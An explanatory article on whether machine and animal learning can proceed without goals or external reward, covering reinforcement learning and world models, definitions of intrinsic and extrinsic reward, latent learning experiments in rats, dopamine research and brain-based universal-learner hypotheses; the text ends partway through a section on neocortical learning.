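# Can learning be free of goals and external reward? Intrinsic and extrinsic reward in machine learning

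## What does it mean to learn without a goal or a reward?

In machine learning, a system learns when a procedure changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in response to data. Most such procedures need a measure of whether a change is an improvement. In reinforcement learning, the measure is reward, a number that the learner receives after acting and is trained to maximize over time. In self-supervised learning, the measure is how accurately the system predicts one part of the data from another, and nobody supplies labels or rewards. Researchers divide reward into two kinds. Extrinsic reward is specific to a task, such as points for winning a game. Intrinsic reward comes from the learner's own experience, such as how surprising or novel an observation is, and isn't tied to any one task.

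People disagree about how much learning depends on goals and rewards. On one view, the core of learning is a general process that works the same way whatever the learner wants and needs no external reward. On the opposing view, a learner without a goal or reward has no basis for deciding what to learn, what to ignore or what counts as getting better. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a fair amount of it is about what the terms mean.

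### A robot that learns from reward

An example is a small robot in a building with four rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 4. A door joins each room to the next, and room 4 has a charger. The robot can move forward or back. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is.

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. The robot observes which room it is in, makes a move, and receives a reward: 1 if it has just reached the charger, 0 otherwise. The learning procedure then changes the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, and the loop starts again from the new room. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, write the record of such a loop as S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on, for states, actions and rewards. The quantity to make large is not the next reward but the return, the sum of all the rewards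 to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from room 1 to the charger collects its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9², or 0.81. From room 3 the return is 1.

The robot starts without these figures. One common procedure, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the return for every pair of room and move, starting at zero. After each move, it shifts the estimate part of the way (say halfway) towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the room just entered. The robot moves at random until it goes forward from room 3 and receives a reward of 1. The estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next trial, the step from room 2 into room 3 brings no reward, but the best estimate for room 3 is now 0.5, so the estimate for going forward from room 2 rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, which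 is 0.225. Over repeated trials, the estimates spread back from the charger to room 1, and a policy that always picks the move with the higher estimate eventually goes forward from every room.

This is useful but narrow, because the robot has learned how good each move is for reaching the charger but not where the moves lead. If a caretaker carries the charger to room 1, the old estimates are wrong and the robot has to correct them by trial and error. Reinforcement learners can also learn a model of their surroundings, but Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, lists the model as an optional part, unlike the reward signal.

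### A robot that only predicts

In the same building, the learner could instead be a predictor trained on a log that someone saved while driving the robot around for an afternoon. Each entry records a room, a move and the room that came next. Given a room and a move, the predictor gives each of the four rooms a probability of coming next. The loss for each entry is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the room that did come next. An untrained predictor that gives every room a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits per entry. Once it gives the correct room a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss, which is calculated without any reference to the charger.

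The result is a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, given what the agent does. The model doesn't choose moves, so the robot also needs a planner, a program that runs candidate sequences of moves through the model and picks one that leads to the destination. The user can name any room as the destination. If the robot is in room 1 and the user names room 4, the model predicts that three moves forward lead there, so the robot makes those moves. If the caretaker moves the charger to a different room, the user can name that room without retraining anything.

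*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a close example of learning without a goal or reward, in an environment of two rooms joined by a door. An encoder turns each 64-by-64-pixel image of the rooms, viewed from above, into a vector z. A predictor takes a vector and an action and produces ẑ, a prediction of the next vector. Training reduces the squared distance between ẑ and the actual z, summed over the steps of a recorded path. Further terms in the training objective stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. The system receives an image of the place it should reach only at test time. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted vectors lie close to the vector for that image.

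The system reached a target in the other room in 79.6 percent of trials with good recordings, but in only 34.4 percent when no recorded path went through the door. A learner that only predicts depends heavily on what its data cover. But missing paths need not prevent success. In the same test, a rival method succeeded in 100 percent of trials with either kind of recording. That method learns a space where distance stands for the number of steps between two states, then trains a policy in it. Sobal and colleagues argue for the planner because, across 23 datasets, it was the only one of six methods to stay competitive in every kind of test, including unfamiliar layouts and a reversed task in which the agent had to avoid a place instead of reaching it.

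### Reward, training objective and goal

A training objective is the quantity that a learning procedure raises or lowers when it changes the system. A goal is a state of the world that a system acts to bring about. The charger-seeking robot has a reward, a training objective and a goal, which are easy to confuse because they all concern the same charger. The predictor has only a training objective. Adding a planner gives it a goal, but still no reward.

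A reward given during training changes the system's parameters, and so what it knows, whereas the planner's distance to the target is used only after training and changes only the next move. One could fairly object that this distance is still a reward, since it is a number the system acts to minimize, and Sobal and colleagues themselves define the test by a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. The difference will matter less to people who accept what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that maximizing expected cumulative reward captures all we mean by goals.

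Reward can also differ from its designer's goal. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

Reward and training objective are harder to distinguish, because one number can serve as both. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns of this confusion in the case of surprise. Many learning rules treat surprise as an error to correct, adjusting parameters to shrink the gap between what the system expected and what it observed. This is different from surprise as a motive, which makes an animal go over and look. In the four-room robot, −log₂ p can be both the predictor's loss and the policy's reward. Training the predictor lowers this number, while training the policy raises it by sending the robot to places where its predictions are still poor.

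Current systems are built with this separation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on its predictions and a separate exploration policy on intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward is blocked from altering the model directly, so it affects the model only through the experience the policy collects. For evaluation, a third component is trained on task reward. During this phase, the task reward does not train the model or the exploration policy.

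### Why "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are hard to define

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, where they distinguish doing something for its own sake from doing it for a prize or a salary. In machine learning, they could be taken to mean that intrinsic reward comes from inside the learner and extrinsic reward from outside, a reading that Barto calls tempting but rejects. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless cites Barto in support when it defines extrinsic reward as reward that comes from the environment or from objects external to the agent.

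His reason depends on the meaning of "agent". In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, a "critic" in the environment sends rewards to the agent. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that this agent is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. An animal's reward signals arise in its own brain, from processes that monitor outside events along with blood sugar, temperature and memory. When someone pats a dog on the head, for example, the dog's nervous system produces the reward signal. So the critic belongs inside the organism but outside the learning component. Similarly, the four-room robot's charger is in room 4, but the code that outputs a 1 when the charging contacts close runs on the robot's own processor. Sutton and Barto still count that code as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and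 the agent must not be able to change it at will.

If that is right, then all reward is intrinsic by location, as Barto and Şimşek say, and location can't be used to separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The same test would also usually make curiosity extrinsic, since curiosity tends to start with an object or event outside the agent.

Barto and Şimşek therefore define extrinsic reward as problem-specific and intrinsic reward as problem-independent. Extrinsic reward comes from a function designed for a particular problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators. Intrinsic reward comes from a function designed to help with a wide class of problems, for example by encouraging exploration or the building of a good model. By this definition, a reward of 1 for reaching the charger is extrinsic and a reward for every badly predicted move is intrinsic, even though the same processor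 computes both.

This distinction is better but not sharp. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room it enters for the first time that day. That looks problem-independent, because knowing the whole building helps with finding a charger, a lost key or a leak. But if the robot's job is to patrol every room at night, the same reward function is problem-specific. The classification depends on which problems someone has in mind. By 2012 Barto himself had given up on a clean division and described a continuum from rewards that bear directly on evolutionary success to those that bear on it remotely, though he still thought the distinction useful.

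Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, also rejects the inside/outside test and classifies motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations serve to acquire material resources or, in a robot, to accomplish the user's goals, and their benefits are immediate. Intrinsic motivations serve to acquire knowledge and skills, which become useful later. As a rough behavioral sign of the difference, he notes that hunger returns some hours after a meal, whereas curiosity about a particular fact tends to disappear permanently once the animal has learned it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the criteria, describing extrinsic reward as both coming from external sources and relating directly to the task.

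Under nearly all of these definitions, intrinsic reward is still reward. A curiosity-driven agent has no task set from outside, but it still learns from reward. People who argue over whether "reward-free" learning is possible sometimes mean learning without an external task and sometimes mean learning without any reward.

### Four questions

The dispute comes apart into four questions:

- Can a system learn without reward?
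- Can it learn without any training objective?
- Can it choose what to observe without a task?
- Can one body of knowledge be better than another without a purpose?

The predictor trained on an afternoon's log learns without any reward, but other cases are harder to classify. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates reward-free training from "pseudo reward-free" training, in which designers who do not know the eventual task make up a set of reward functions and train the agent on those. A robot that practiced reaching each of the four rooms, with a reward of 1 for every arrival, would be pseudo reward-free, because it learned from reward even though no user gave it a task.

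The same predictor does have a training objective, because it learns by lowering a loss. The robot could instead keep a table and tally where each move from each room leads. Suppose it goes forward from room 2 twenty times, reaches room 3 nineteen times, and slips and stays put once. It now predicts room 3 with probability 0.95. The program never computes an error, but 0.95 is also the probability that minimizes the average of −log₂ p over those twenty entries, so a statistician can describe the tally as minimizing a loss. Whether this is learning without an objective depends on whether the objective has to be part of the procedure or only has to fit what the procedure does.

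The person driving the robot chose what it observed, not the predictor or the tally, and if the drive never reached room 4, the log contains no data about room 4. A robot that drives itself needs some rule for moving. Random moves are good enough in a small building, where a robot starting from room 1 reaches room 4 after 12 moves on average. In a row of 400 rooms, reaching the far end takes 159,600 random moves on average, compared with 399 for a robot that goes straight there. Exploration proper, which means acting in order to gain information, needs a better rule, such as a policy that is rewarded where predictions are poor. A robot with such a policy chooses its observations without a task, but it still learns from reward.

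Suppose that, after training, one robot predicts perfectly where the doors lead but predicts poorly how daylight shifts across the floor, and another does the reverse. If one were at least as good at every prediction and better at some, we could rank them without considering a purpose. Here, even average loss can't settle the ranking, because it depends on how many entries in the log concern doors and how many concern daylight. Someone who wants a robot to reach the charger should choose the first, while someone deciding where to put houseplants might prefer the second. Keller and colleagues face this problem when they ask how to value experience without a task. They consider experience valuable insofar as it supports a model that can predict the outcomes of actions and guide later behavior, and they measure that value by how well agents then perform on specific tasks. Their evaluation therefore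 depends on a purpose that they kept out of the model's training.

Researchers who build self-supervised world models, such as Yann LeCun, a co-author of the two-room study, tend to think that a system can learn without reward, although their systems all have a training objective. Those who work on artificial curiosity tend to think that an agent can choose what to observe without being given a task. One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, treats a more accurate world model as the whole point of intrinsic motivation, whereas Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. Sutton, who includes a goal in his definition of a learning agent, is the best-known proponent of the view that learning requires one.

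## Do animals and people learn without reward?

Psychologists began testing in the 1920s whether rats need reward to learn. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat starts at one end of a maze with food at the other, and the experimenter counts how often it turns into a blind alley. The count falls over repeated trials. Clark Hull, a leading theorist of reinforcement, held that the food causes this learning by strengthening the responses that lead to the food. His rival Edward Tolman held that a rat learns the layout by moving through the maze, and that food only gives it a reason to use what it knows. If Tolman was right, rats should show latent learning, which happens without reward and appears in behavior only once there is a reason to use it.

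### Rats that learned before the food arrived

*Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of four decades of this research, treats H. C. Blodgett's 1929 experiment as the first important one. Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze with an empty food box at the end. On the seventh day, the rats entered as many blind alleys as on the first. He then put food in the box, and almost at once they made nearly as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start.

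Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known version in 1930. Doors and curtains in their maze kept a rat from seeing that a turn led nowhere until it had taken it. One group of hungry rats always found food at the end, one group never did, and one group found it only from the eleventh trial on. University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching page, gives these average numbers of wrong turns:

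| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every trial | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from trial 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the middle row first found food at the end of trial 11, so it could not affect their route until trial 12. One meal was enough for them to perform as well as rats that had eaten there eleven times.

The four-room robot helps explain why the sudden drop matters. Suppose the robot wanders for a week in a building with no charger. If it uses Q-learning, all its estimates stay at zero. When a charger appears in room 4 and the robot reaches it once, only the estimate for going forward from room 3 changes, so the robot still moves randomly through rooms 1 and 2. A robot that spent the week building a world model can plan the whole route once the charger's location is added to the model. The late-fed rats behaved more like the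 robot with the model. Some versions of Q-learning learn faster by passing credit back along the entire path after one success, but they also credit any wrong turns on that path.

The counts come from a teaching version of the graphs, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the exact values. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* reports that after trial 11 the late-fed rats reached the end sooner than the always-fed rats, while on the Florida page the two groups are about level. Ormrod (2008) infers that the late-fed rats must have been learning as much as the always-fed rats during the first ten days, but that goes a little too far, since two groups can make equally few errors without knowing the same things. The never-fed rats' errors fell by almost half, so some of their learning was not latent, and something other than food led them to act on it.

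### Was leaving the maze a reward?

Defenders of reinforcement answered that even the unfed rats may have received a small reward for reaching the end of the maze, because the experimenters then took them out. Removal ended their confinement in a strange place, and the rats may also have found the handling pleasant. This small reward could have strengthened the correct turns before any food appeared.

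Hull revised his theory along these lines. In Croake's account, reward during training builds habit strength (sHr). A separate quantity, incentive motivation (K), activates the habit, producing a readiness to respond (sEr). A weak reward can therefore build a habit that barely shows in behavior until a better reward raises K.

Suppose someone lifts the robot out whenever it reaches room 4, and this counts as a reward of 0.01. After enough trials, its estimates in room 3 are 0.01 for going forward and 0.0081 for going back, a difference d of 0.0019. Suppose also that the robot chooses with some randomness, going forward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/0.05)). It then goes forward from room 3 about 51 percent of the time, and an observer would think it had learned nothing. If the arrival of a charger multiplies every estimate by 100, d becomes 0.19 and the probability rises to 98 percent. Ordinary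 Q-learning has no such multiplier, so K is an extra assumption, but a theory that includes it predicts the same sudden improvement as Tolman's.

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl suggested a different hidden reward in 1951. They let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. After two days, the rats tended to avoid the blind alleys, and MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping from a dead end is itself reinforcing. This would also explain why Tolman and Honzik's rats improved even when they were never fed in the maze.

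To answer such objections, other experimenters looked for designs in which a hidden reward could not favor the correct route. C. E. Buxton (1940) put rats into a maze of 12 T-shaped units for three nights. He set them down and picked them up at varying points, so that any reward from being taken out would not favor the box that would later hold food. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in that box before placing it at the start. Rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the food than rats that had not.

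J. P. Seward's 1949 experiment is even harder to explain by reward. His rats explored a T-shaped maze for 30 minutes on each of three days. On the fourth day, each rat explored alone for three minutes and waited about 25 minutes in a separate box. Seward then placed it directly in one of the maze's two end boxes, where it found food, and afterwards moved it to the start. Most of the rats turned toward the box where they had just eaten. Rats that had gone through the same steps without exploring the maze chose correctly no more often than chance. To choose correctly, a rat needed to know which way each box lay. Food could not have strengthened the correct turn, because no rat had made a turn to get it. Any reward from exploring the maze or being removed from it would not have favored the side that later held food.

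Experiments with electric shock give similar results. In one that Croake reviews, rats explored a row of six compartments and then received a shock in a separate copy of one of the end compartments. Back in the row, 53 of 80 rats headed away from the end that matched the copy, compared with the 40 expected by chance. The rats had learned where that end was before the shock gave them a reason to avoid it.

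### How strong is the rat evidence?

Croake sorts the experiments into four designs, following a scheme that Donald Thistlethwaite published in 1951. Counting the studies he lists as positive and negative gives this record:

| Design | Latent learning | No latent learning |
|---|---|---|
| Run rats with little or no reward, then add a reward | 6 | 2 |
| Let rats explore freely, then add a reward or shock | 9 | 2 |
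| Train rats that need neither food nor water in a maze containing them, then make the rats hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Train hungry or thirsty rats in a maze that also holds something they don't need, then change the need | 6 | 11 |

The failures in the last row matter for the question of goals because those rats had a strong goal during training. A thirsty rat that runs to water every day often fails to find the food on the other side of the maze when it is later hungry. Croake attributes this to the strong drive, which distracts the animal from noticing what it has no use for. The rat may instead know where the food is but keep running to the water out of habit.

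E. L. Walker's 1951 experiment fits the habit explanation. After ten days of training, 95 percent of his thirsty rats chose the water side. He then removed the water for seven days, until they chose the two sides equally often. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side significantly more often than chance. But they had also visited the food side much more during those seven days than before, and may have learned about the food then. Either way, having a goal can help an animal learn about its surroundings, but it can also narrow what the animal learns, or at least what it can put to use.

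Croake concludes that latent learning is real and that the free-exploration experiments are the most revealing. His tally of experiments is weaker evidence for latent learning than it looks. He lists a 1946 experiment by H. W. Karn and J. M. Porter as positive, although he reports that its results were not statistically significant. He attributes many of the failures, after the fact, to dry food where Blodgett had used wet mash, end boxes that looked too much alike, or a sample of only 12 rats. These explanations are plausible, but he scrutinizes the successes less. He does suggest that in one of them, removal from the end box may have acted as a reward. One of the two studies that he thinks rule out reinforcement most convincingly is his own. He also reports that a study of 65 earthworms found no latent learning.

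Textbooks have often been less careful. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks from 1948 to 2004. He considers it wrong to say that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning does not need reinforcement, or that behavioral theories could not explain the results. He also disputes the common claim that B. F. Skinner thought reinforcement was necessary for learning, which Croake also makes.

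Jensen is right about "unequivocally". Still, Seward's design makes it hard to believe that rats learn a layout only when a reward follows the correct turn. But counting wrong turns can't establish whether the rats' brains produced some other reward while they explored.

### Monkeys and mice that explore on their own

In work published around 1950, Harry Harlow gave monkeys mechanical puzzles to take apart. They got no food for success, but they worked at the puzzles and got better at them. Hull's theory had trouble explaining this, because opening a latch relieves neither hunger nor thirst. Harlow explained it by proposing a "manipulation drive", a motive satisfied by handling objects. Under this explanation, working on the puzzle is itself rewarding. The results are evidence against the idea that all reward comes from bodily needs, but not against the idea that learning needs reward.

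In 2021, Rosenberg and colleagues let mice move freely between their home cage and a branching labyrinth, without an experimenter handing them rewards for reaching a particular place. The mice explored extensively even when the labyrinth had no water. Thirsty mice that could find water there learned much faster than mice do in standard laboratory tasks, where they often need long training to make one simple choice.

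Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple rules about which way to turn at a junction accounted for most of the mice's exploration. A mouse following such rules covers the labyrinth efficiently without remembering where it has been, so its exploration alone doesn't prove that it has learned a map. Exploration gives an animal the chance to learn, but showing what it learned requires a separate test, such as Seward's.

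In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Zhong and colleagues looked for learning in the brain instead of in behavior. They recorded activity in the visual cortex of two groups of mice. One group learned to tell images apart for a reward, and the other saw the same images with no task and no reward. Most of the changes seen in the rewarded mice as they learned also appeared in the unrewarded mice. Without the unrewarded group, these changes would have looked like an effect of the task. Only the mice with the task showed a signal that built up as they expected a reward. Seeing the images beforehand also helped mice learn a rewarded task.

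This is close to what Tolman proposed, with images in place of a maze. It also suggests that exposure is enough to change how the brain represents images, while reward teaches the animal what to do about them. However, the result covers only one kind of learning, distinguishing images. The unrewarded mice were also awake and moving, and could have found the images interesting.

### Dopamine when there is nothing to eat or drink

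Research on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, gives some support to that last possibility. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much as the Q-learning robot raises or lowers an estimate after comparing it with what happened. If these neurons also respond when the experimenter has provided no reward, then an experiment that looks reward-free may still produce reward signals in the brain.

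In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested whether monkeys would seek information that had no effect on their reward. The monkeys could choose to see either a cue that indicated the size of a coming reward or one that gave no information. They preferred the informative cue, and dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of reward also responded to the prospect of information.

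The monkeys in the experiment were performing a task for reward, and the information was about a reward they wanted. They may have liked knowing in advance because the information concerned a drink, and the layout of an empty maze may not have the same appeal. So the experiment doesn't quite show that a rat is rewarded as it explores an unfamiliar maze, though the rat could be if the brain treats information as something like reward.

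Markowitz and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, while mice moved around an open space with no task or reward. Dopamine rose and fell as the mice made brief movements such as turns and rears. When a movement came with more dopamine, the mouse tended to make that movement more often in the following minutes. The researchers could produce a similar effect by triggering dopamine release when a mouse made a movement they had chosen, which indicates that dopamine was changing behavior and not just accompanying it.

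So even a mouse that seems to be doing nothing in particular is undergoing something like reinforcement. This makes an empty food box weaker evidence that an animal is learning without reward. But it doesn't show that dopamine stores the layout of a maze or the look of an image. Markowitz and colleagues studied which movements a mouse repeats, while Tolman made a claim about what a rat knows. Both could be right if dopamine affects where an animal goes and other processes record what it finds there. Keller and colleagues' system has a similar split between its exploration policy and its world model.

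Seeing a reward may also direct learning that doesn't depend on reward. Simply Psychology describes a 2015 experiment by Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues on place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. After a rat saw a reward in a part of a maze it had never entered, its place cells fired in sequences that matched a path through that part. The reward seems to have influenced which route the rat's brain prepared.

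### Prizes and interest in people

Nearly all the evidence for latent learning comes from hungry rats in mazes, and Simply Psychology warns that applying it to people is an extrapolation. Everyday experience suggests that people may also learn this way. For example, a passenger on a familiar bus route may never think about the pharmacy on the corner, yet remember where it is when she needs one. But nobody controlled her rewards, and she may have looked out of the window because she enjoyed it, which would be a reward in itself.

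Experiments on people have more often tested the effect of adding a reward to an activity that they already like. Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles, and Mark Lepper and his colleagues promised young children an award for drawing. The researchers later watched what people did when they were free to choose and no further reward was offered. Those who had worked for an expected reward tended to spend less time on the activity than those who had not. In Lepper's study, a surprise award did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend more on the promise of an award than on the award itself.

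Adding the two kinds of reward, which is the simplest way to combine them, doesn't predict this drop in interest. Suppose a child gets an intrinsic reward of 1 from drawing, and a prize adds 2. A learner that tracks the sum will raise its estimate of the reward from 1 to 3 while the prize lasts, then lower it to 1, but no further, when the prize stops. One explanation for the lower interest is that the prize changes how people understand the activity, so that they see drawing as something one does for awards. Another is that 1 is disappointing after 3, in which case the effect might fade with time.

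Psychologists still dispute how large and how general the effect is, and their answers depend a lot on which studies they combine. A prize for doing well, unlike one for taking part, also tells people that they are good at something, and praise can increase interest. The activity matters too, because a prize can't destroy interest in a task that bored people from the start. Deci's and Lepper's experiments support the claim that an expected prize can reduce later interest in something enjoyable, but not the broader claim that rewards generally discourage people.

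Even that claim is about interest, not directly about learning. Someone who draws less afterwards will probably learn less about drawing, but only because they practice less.

### Problems without a specific goal

John Sweller's research on problem solving provides more direct evidence about learning, but with goals instead of prizes. He compared students who had to find one particular unknown with students who could work out whatever they liked. The students without a specific goal often learned more about the methods and did better on later problems.

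For example, suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared for 5 seconds. In a conventional problem, the student has to find how far it travels. A novice who doesn't know the distance formula has to work backward from distance to average speed, then to final speed, then to acceleration, while keeping all of these steps in mind. In a goal-free version, the student calculates as many quantities as she can. She can go straight from the acceleration to the final speed, 10 meters per second, then to the average speed, 5 meters per second, and then to the distance, 25 meters. She gets the same answers, but at each step she only has to notice what follows from what she already has.

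Sweller's explanation is that comparing the current position with the goal takes up mental capacity needed for learning how the steps fit together. A student can therefore reach the answer but remember little about how she got there. The thirsty rats' failure to learn where the food was may be loosely related, although being thirsty is very different from working on a physics problem.

The finding is good evidence that a more specific goal doesn't always produce more learning, but it does little to show that people can learn without any goal. "Calculate as many quantities as possible" is still an instruction, and the students have ordinary reasons to follow it, such as pleasing a teacher. The problem also has only a few quantities worth calculating, because someone chose it to teach a particular topic. The same students might spend their time on something useless if they had a whole physics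 textbook and no instructions.

### What an empty food box cannot show

An experimenter can withhold food, prizes and praise, but can't withhold any reward that the animal's brain produces when it sees something new or gets out of a dead end. Barto argues that reward signals arise inside the animal even when the food is outside it. Evolution may have made novelty rewarding because knowledge of the surroundings is often useful. So an experiment without visible reward shows that learning can happen without that reward, but doesn't show whether it can happen without any reward at all.

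If an experimenter blocked dopamine while an animal explored a maze, the result would be hard to interpret. An animal without normal dopamine signals may hardly move, and so fail to learn the maze because it never sees it. The experimenter could instead carry the animal through the maze or show it images, as Zhong and colleagues did, so that every animal has the same experience. If the animal still learned with its dopamine blocked, that would be strong evidence that learning doesn't need dopamine, though some other signal could still be acting as a reward.

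If the only evidence for a hidden reward is that the animal learned, no experiment could disprove the claim that all learning needs reward. MacCorquodale and Meehl's explanation is better because it names a specific reward, escape from blind alleys, and so predicts which turns a rat will learn to avoid. But it doesn't predict that Seward's rats would turn toward a box where they had just eaten. To explain that result by internal reward, one has to suppose that the reward led the rats to store the layout of the maze, not just to repeat a turn. That is possible, and it would bring the reward theory much closer to Tolman's.

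## Can one learning procedure serve every goal?

Rats that had explored a maze could later use what they had learned to find food or avoid a shock. The universal-learner hypothesis applies a similar idea to the learning procedure itself. Under this hypothesis, one general procedure does most of an intelligent system's learning and the system's goals come from elsewhere, so changing the goals would not require a different procedure.

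A learning procedure could be "universal" in the sense that it works on any kind of data, such as sights or sounds, without working for every goal. Even a procedure that works for every goal may need to have a goal. Q-learning, for example, works with any reward function but learns nothing if the reward is always zero.

### One circuit for sight and sound

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, repeats much the same circuit everywhere. On this view, the areas for vision, hearing and movement differ mainly in their connections. If these areas have similar circuits, they may also share a learning procedure.

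Experiments that reroute sensory signals support this. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported on ferrets whose eyes sent signals to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does. Related tests suggested that the ferrets could see with it, though less well than with a normal visual cortex.

Critics reply that each kind of processing happens in about the same part of the brain in nearly everyone, and that damage to one area can cause a lasting and specific disability, such as an inability to recognize faces. The consistent layout isn't a serious problem for the hypothesis, because an area that receives signals from the eyes would specialize in sight even if it could have learned something else. The lasting disabilities are harder to explain, since a general learner should be able to move the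 work to another area. People often recover abilities after brain damage, but not always.

The researchers in the ferret experiment changed the input to the auditory cortex but not what the ferrets wanted, so the experiment doesn't show whether one learning procedure can serve different goals. Mountcastle's proposal also leaves open whether reward is part of the learning procedure.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, describes the neocortex in his book *A Thousand Brains* as learning a model of the world that has no goals or values of its own, while older parts of the brain supply drives such as hunger. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a similar picture of the brain, compares Hawkins's neocortex to a map sitting on a table. He objects that Hawkins also identifies "us" with the neocortex and hopes that we will overrule the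 old brain to build a better future, which a model without values couldn't want. Byrnes is right about the contradiction, but it doesn't affect the claim that the neocortex can learn its model without having goals.

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2015 that the brain is a "universal learning machine". His machine starts with three ingredients: a prior, which makes some models of the world more likely than others before any data arrive; a utility function, which scores outcomes; and a general learning procedure. Reward is therefore part of the machine by definition, though almost any utility function would do. He thinks evolution supplied the brain's learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplied nearly everything else.

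### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate basic functions such as hunger and breathing. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he argues that the Learning Subsystem starts out producing useless signals, like a neural network with random parameters, and becomes useful only through experience.

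This doesn't make it a blank slate, because the genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast different areas learn. Together, these make some patterns easier to learn than others. Byrnes would even count 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex as learning from scratch, though he believes the cortex mostly runs variations on one algorithm.

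The Learning Subsystem receives reward signals from outside itself, from the Steering Subsystem. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, so two similar learning algorithms learn to do very different things. Only some parts of the Learning Subsystem receive the main reward signal. The rest can learn in other ways, such as by predicting upcoming sensory input.

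According to Byrnes, a cortex without any steering could still build a model of the world, but it would have no motives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he illustrates this with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. The example supports his point about motives, but MuZero is a poor analogy for a cortex because without reward it would have no useful world model either. Its model learns to predict rewards, future returns and its own choice of moves, not what will appear on the screen.

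Byrnes also suspects that a brain needs some innate curiosity early in life. An experienced system that wants to invent a better solar cell can look for information because it has learned that information helps, but a beginner has not learned this yet. Curiosity alone may not be enough, because a curious system could spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns seem to innately attend to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects that an artificial system would need something similar. If he is right, a learning procedure can be general but still needs innate guidance about what to learn from.

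Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis of learning from scratch, because they think evolution built many specialized mechanisms into the mind. Studies of babies can't easily settle the matter, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and a skill present at birth may come from the brainstem instead of the cortex. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is some evidence for it, but people can also find satisfying explanations within a mistaken framework.

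Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an intermediate possibility, which its author first proposed in 2016. Evolution may have built many specific cost functions, or training objectives, each training a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. The rule for changing connections between neurons could then be the same in every species, while the objectives differ. It would then be misleading to say that learning works the same way whatever the animal needs, because those needs would have shaped what each part of the cortex learns.

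### A cortex that learns from its own predictions

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, gives a much more detailed account of a cortex that learns without reward. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, argues that the neocortex repeatedly predicts what will happen next and then learns from the difference between the prediction and the outcome. Each cycle takes about 200 milliseconds:

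1. Many areas of the cortex send weak signals to the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain. Together these signals produce a pattern of activity there, which is the prediction.
2. A few very strong signals, from areas closer to the senses, then impose a different pattern, which represents what actually happened.
3. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other.
4. Connections strengthen where activity rises from prediction to outcome, and weaken where it falls.

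O'Reilly shows that these changes approximate backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter of a neural network contributed to an error. He considers backpropagation the only learning method proven to scale to human-level intelligence.

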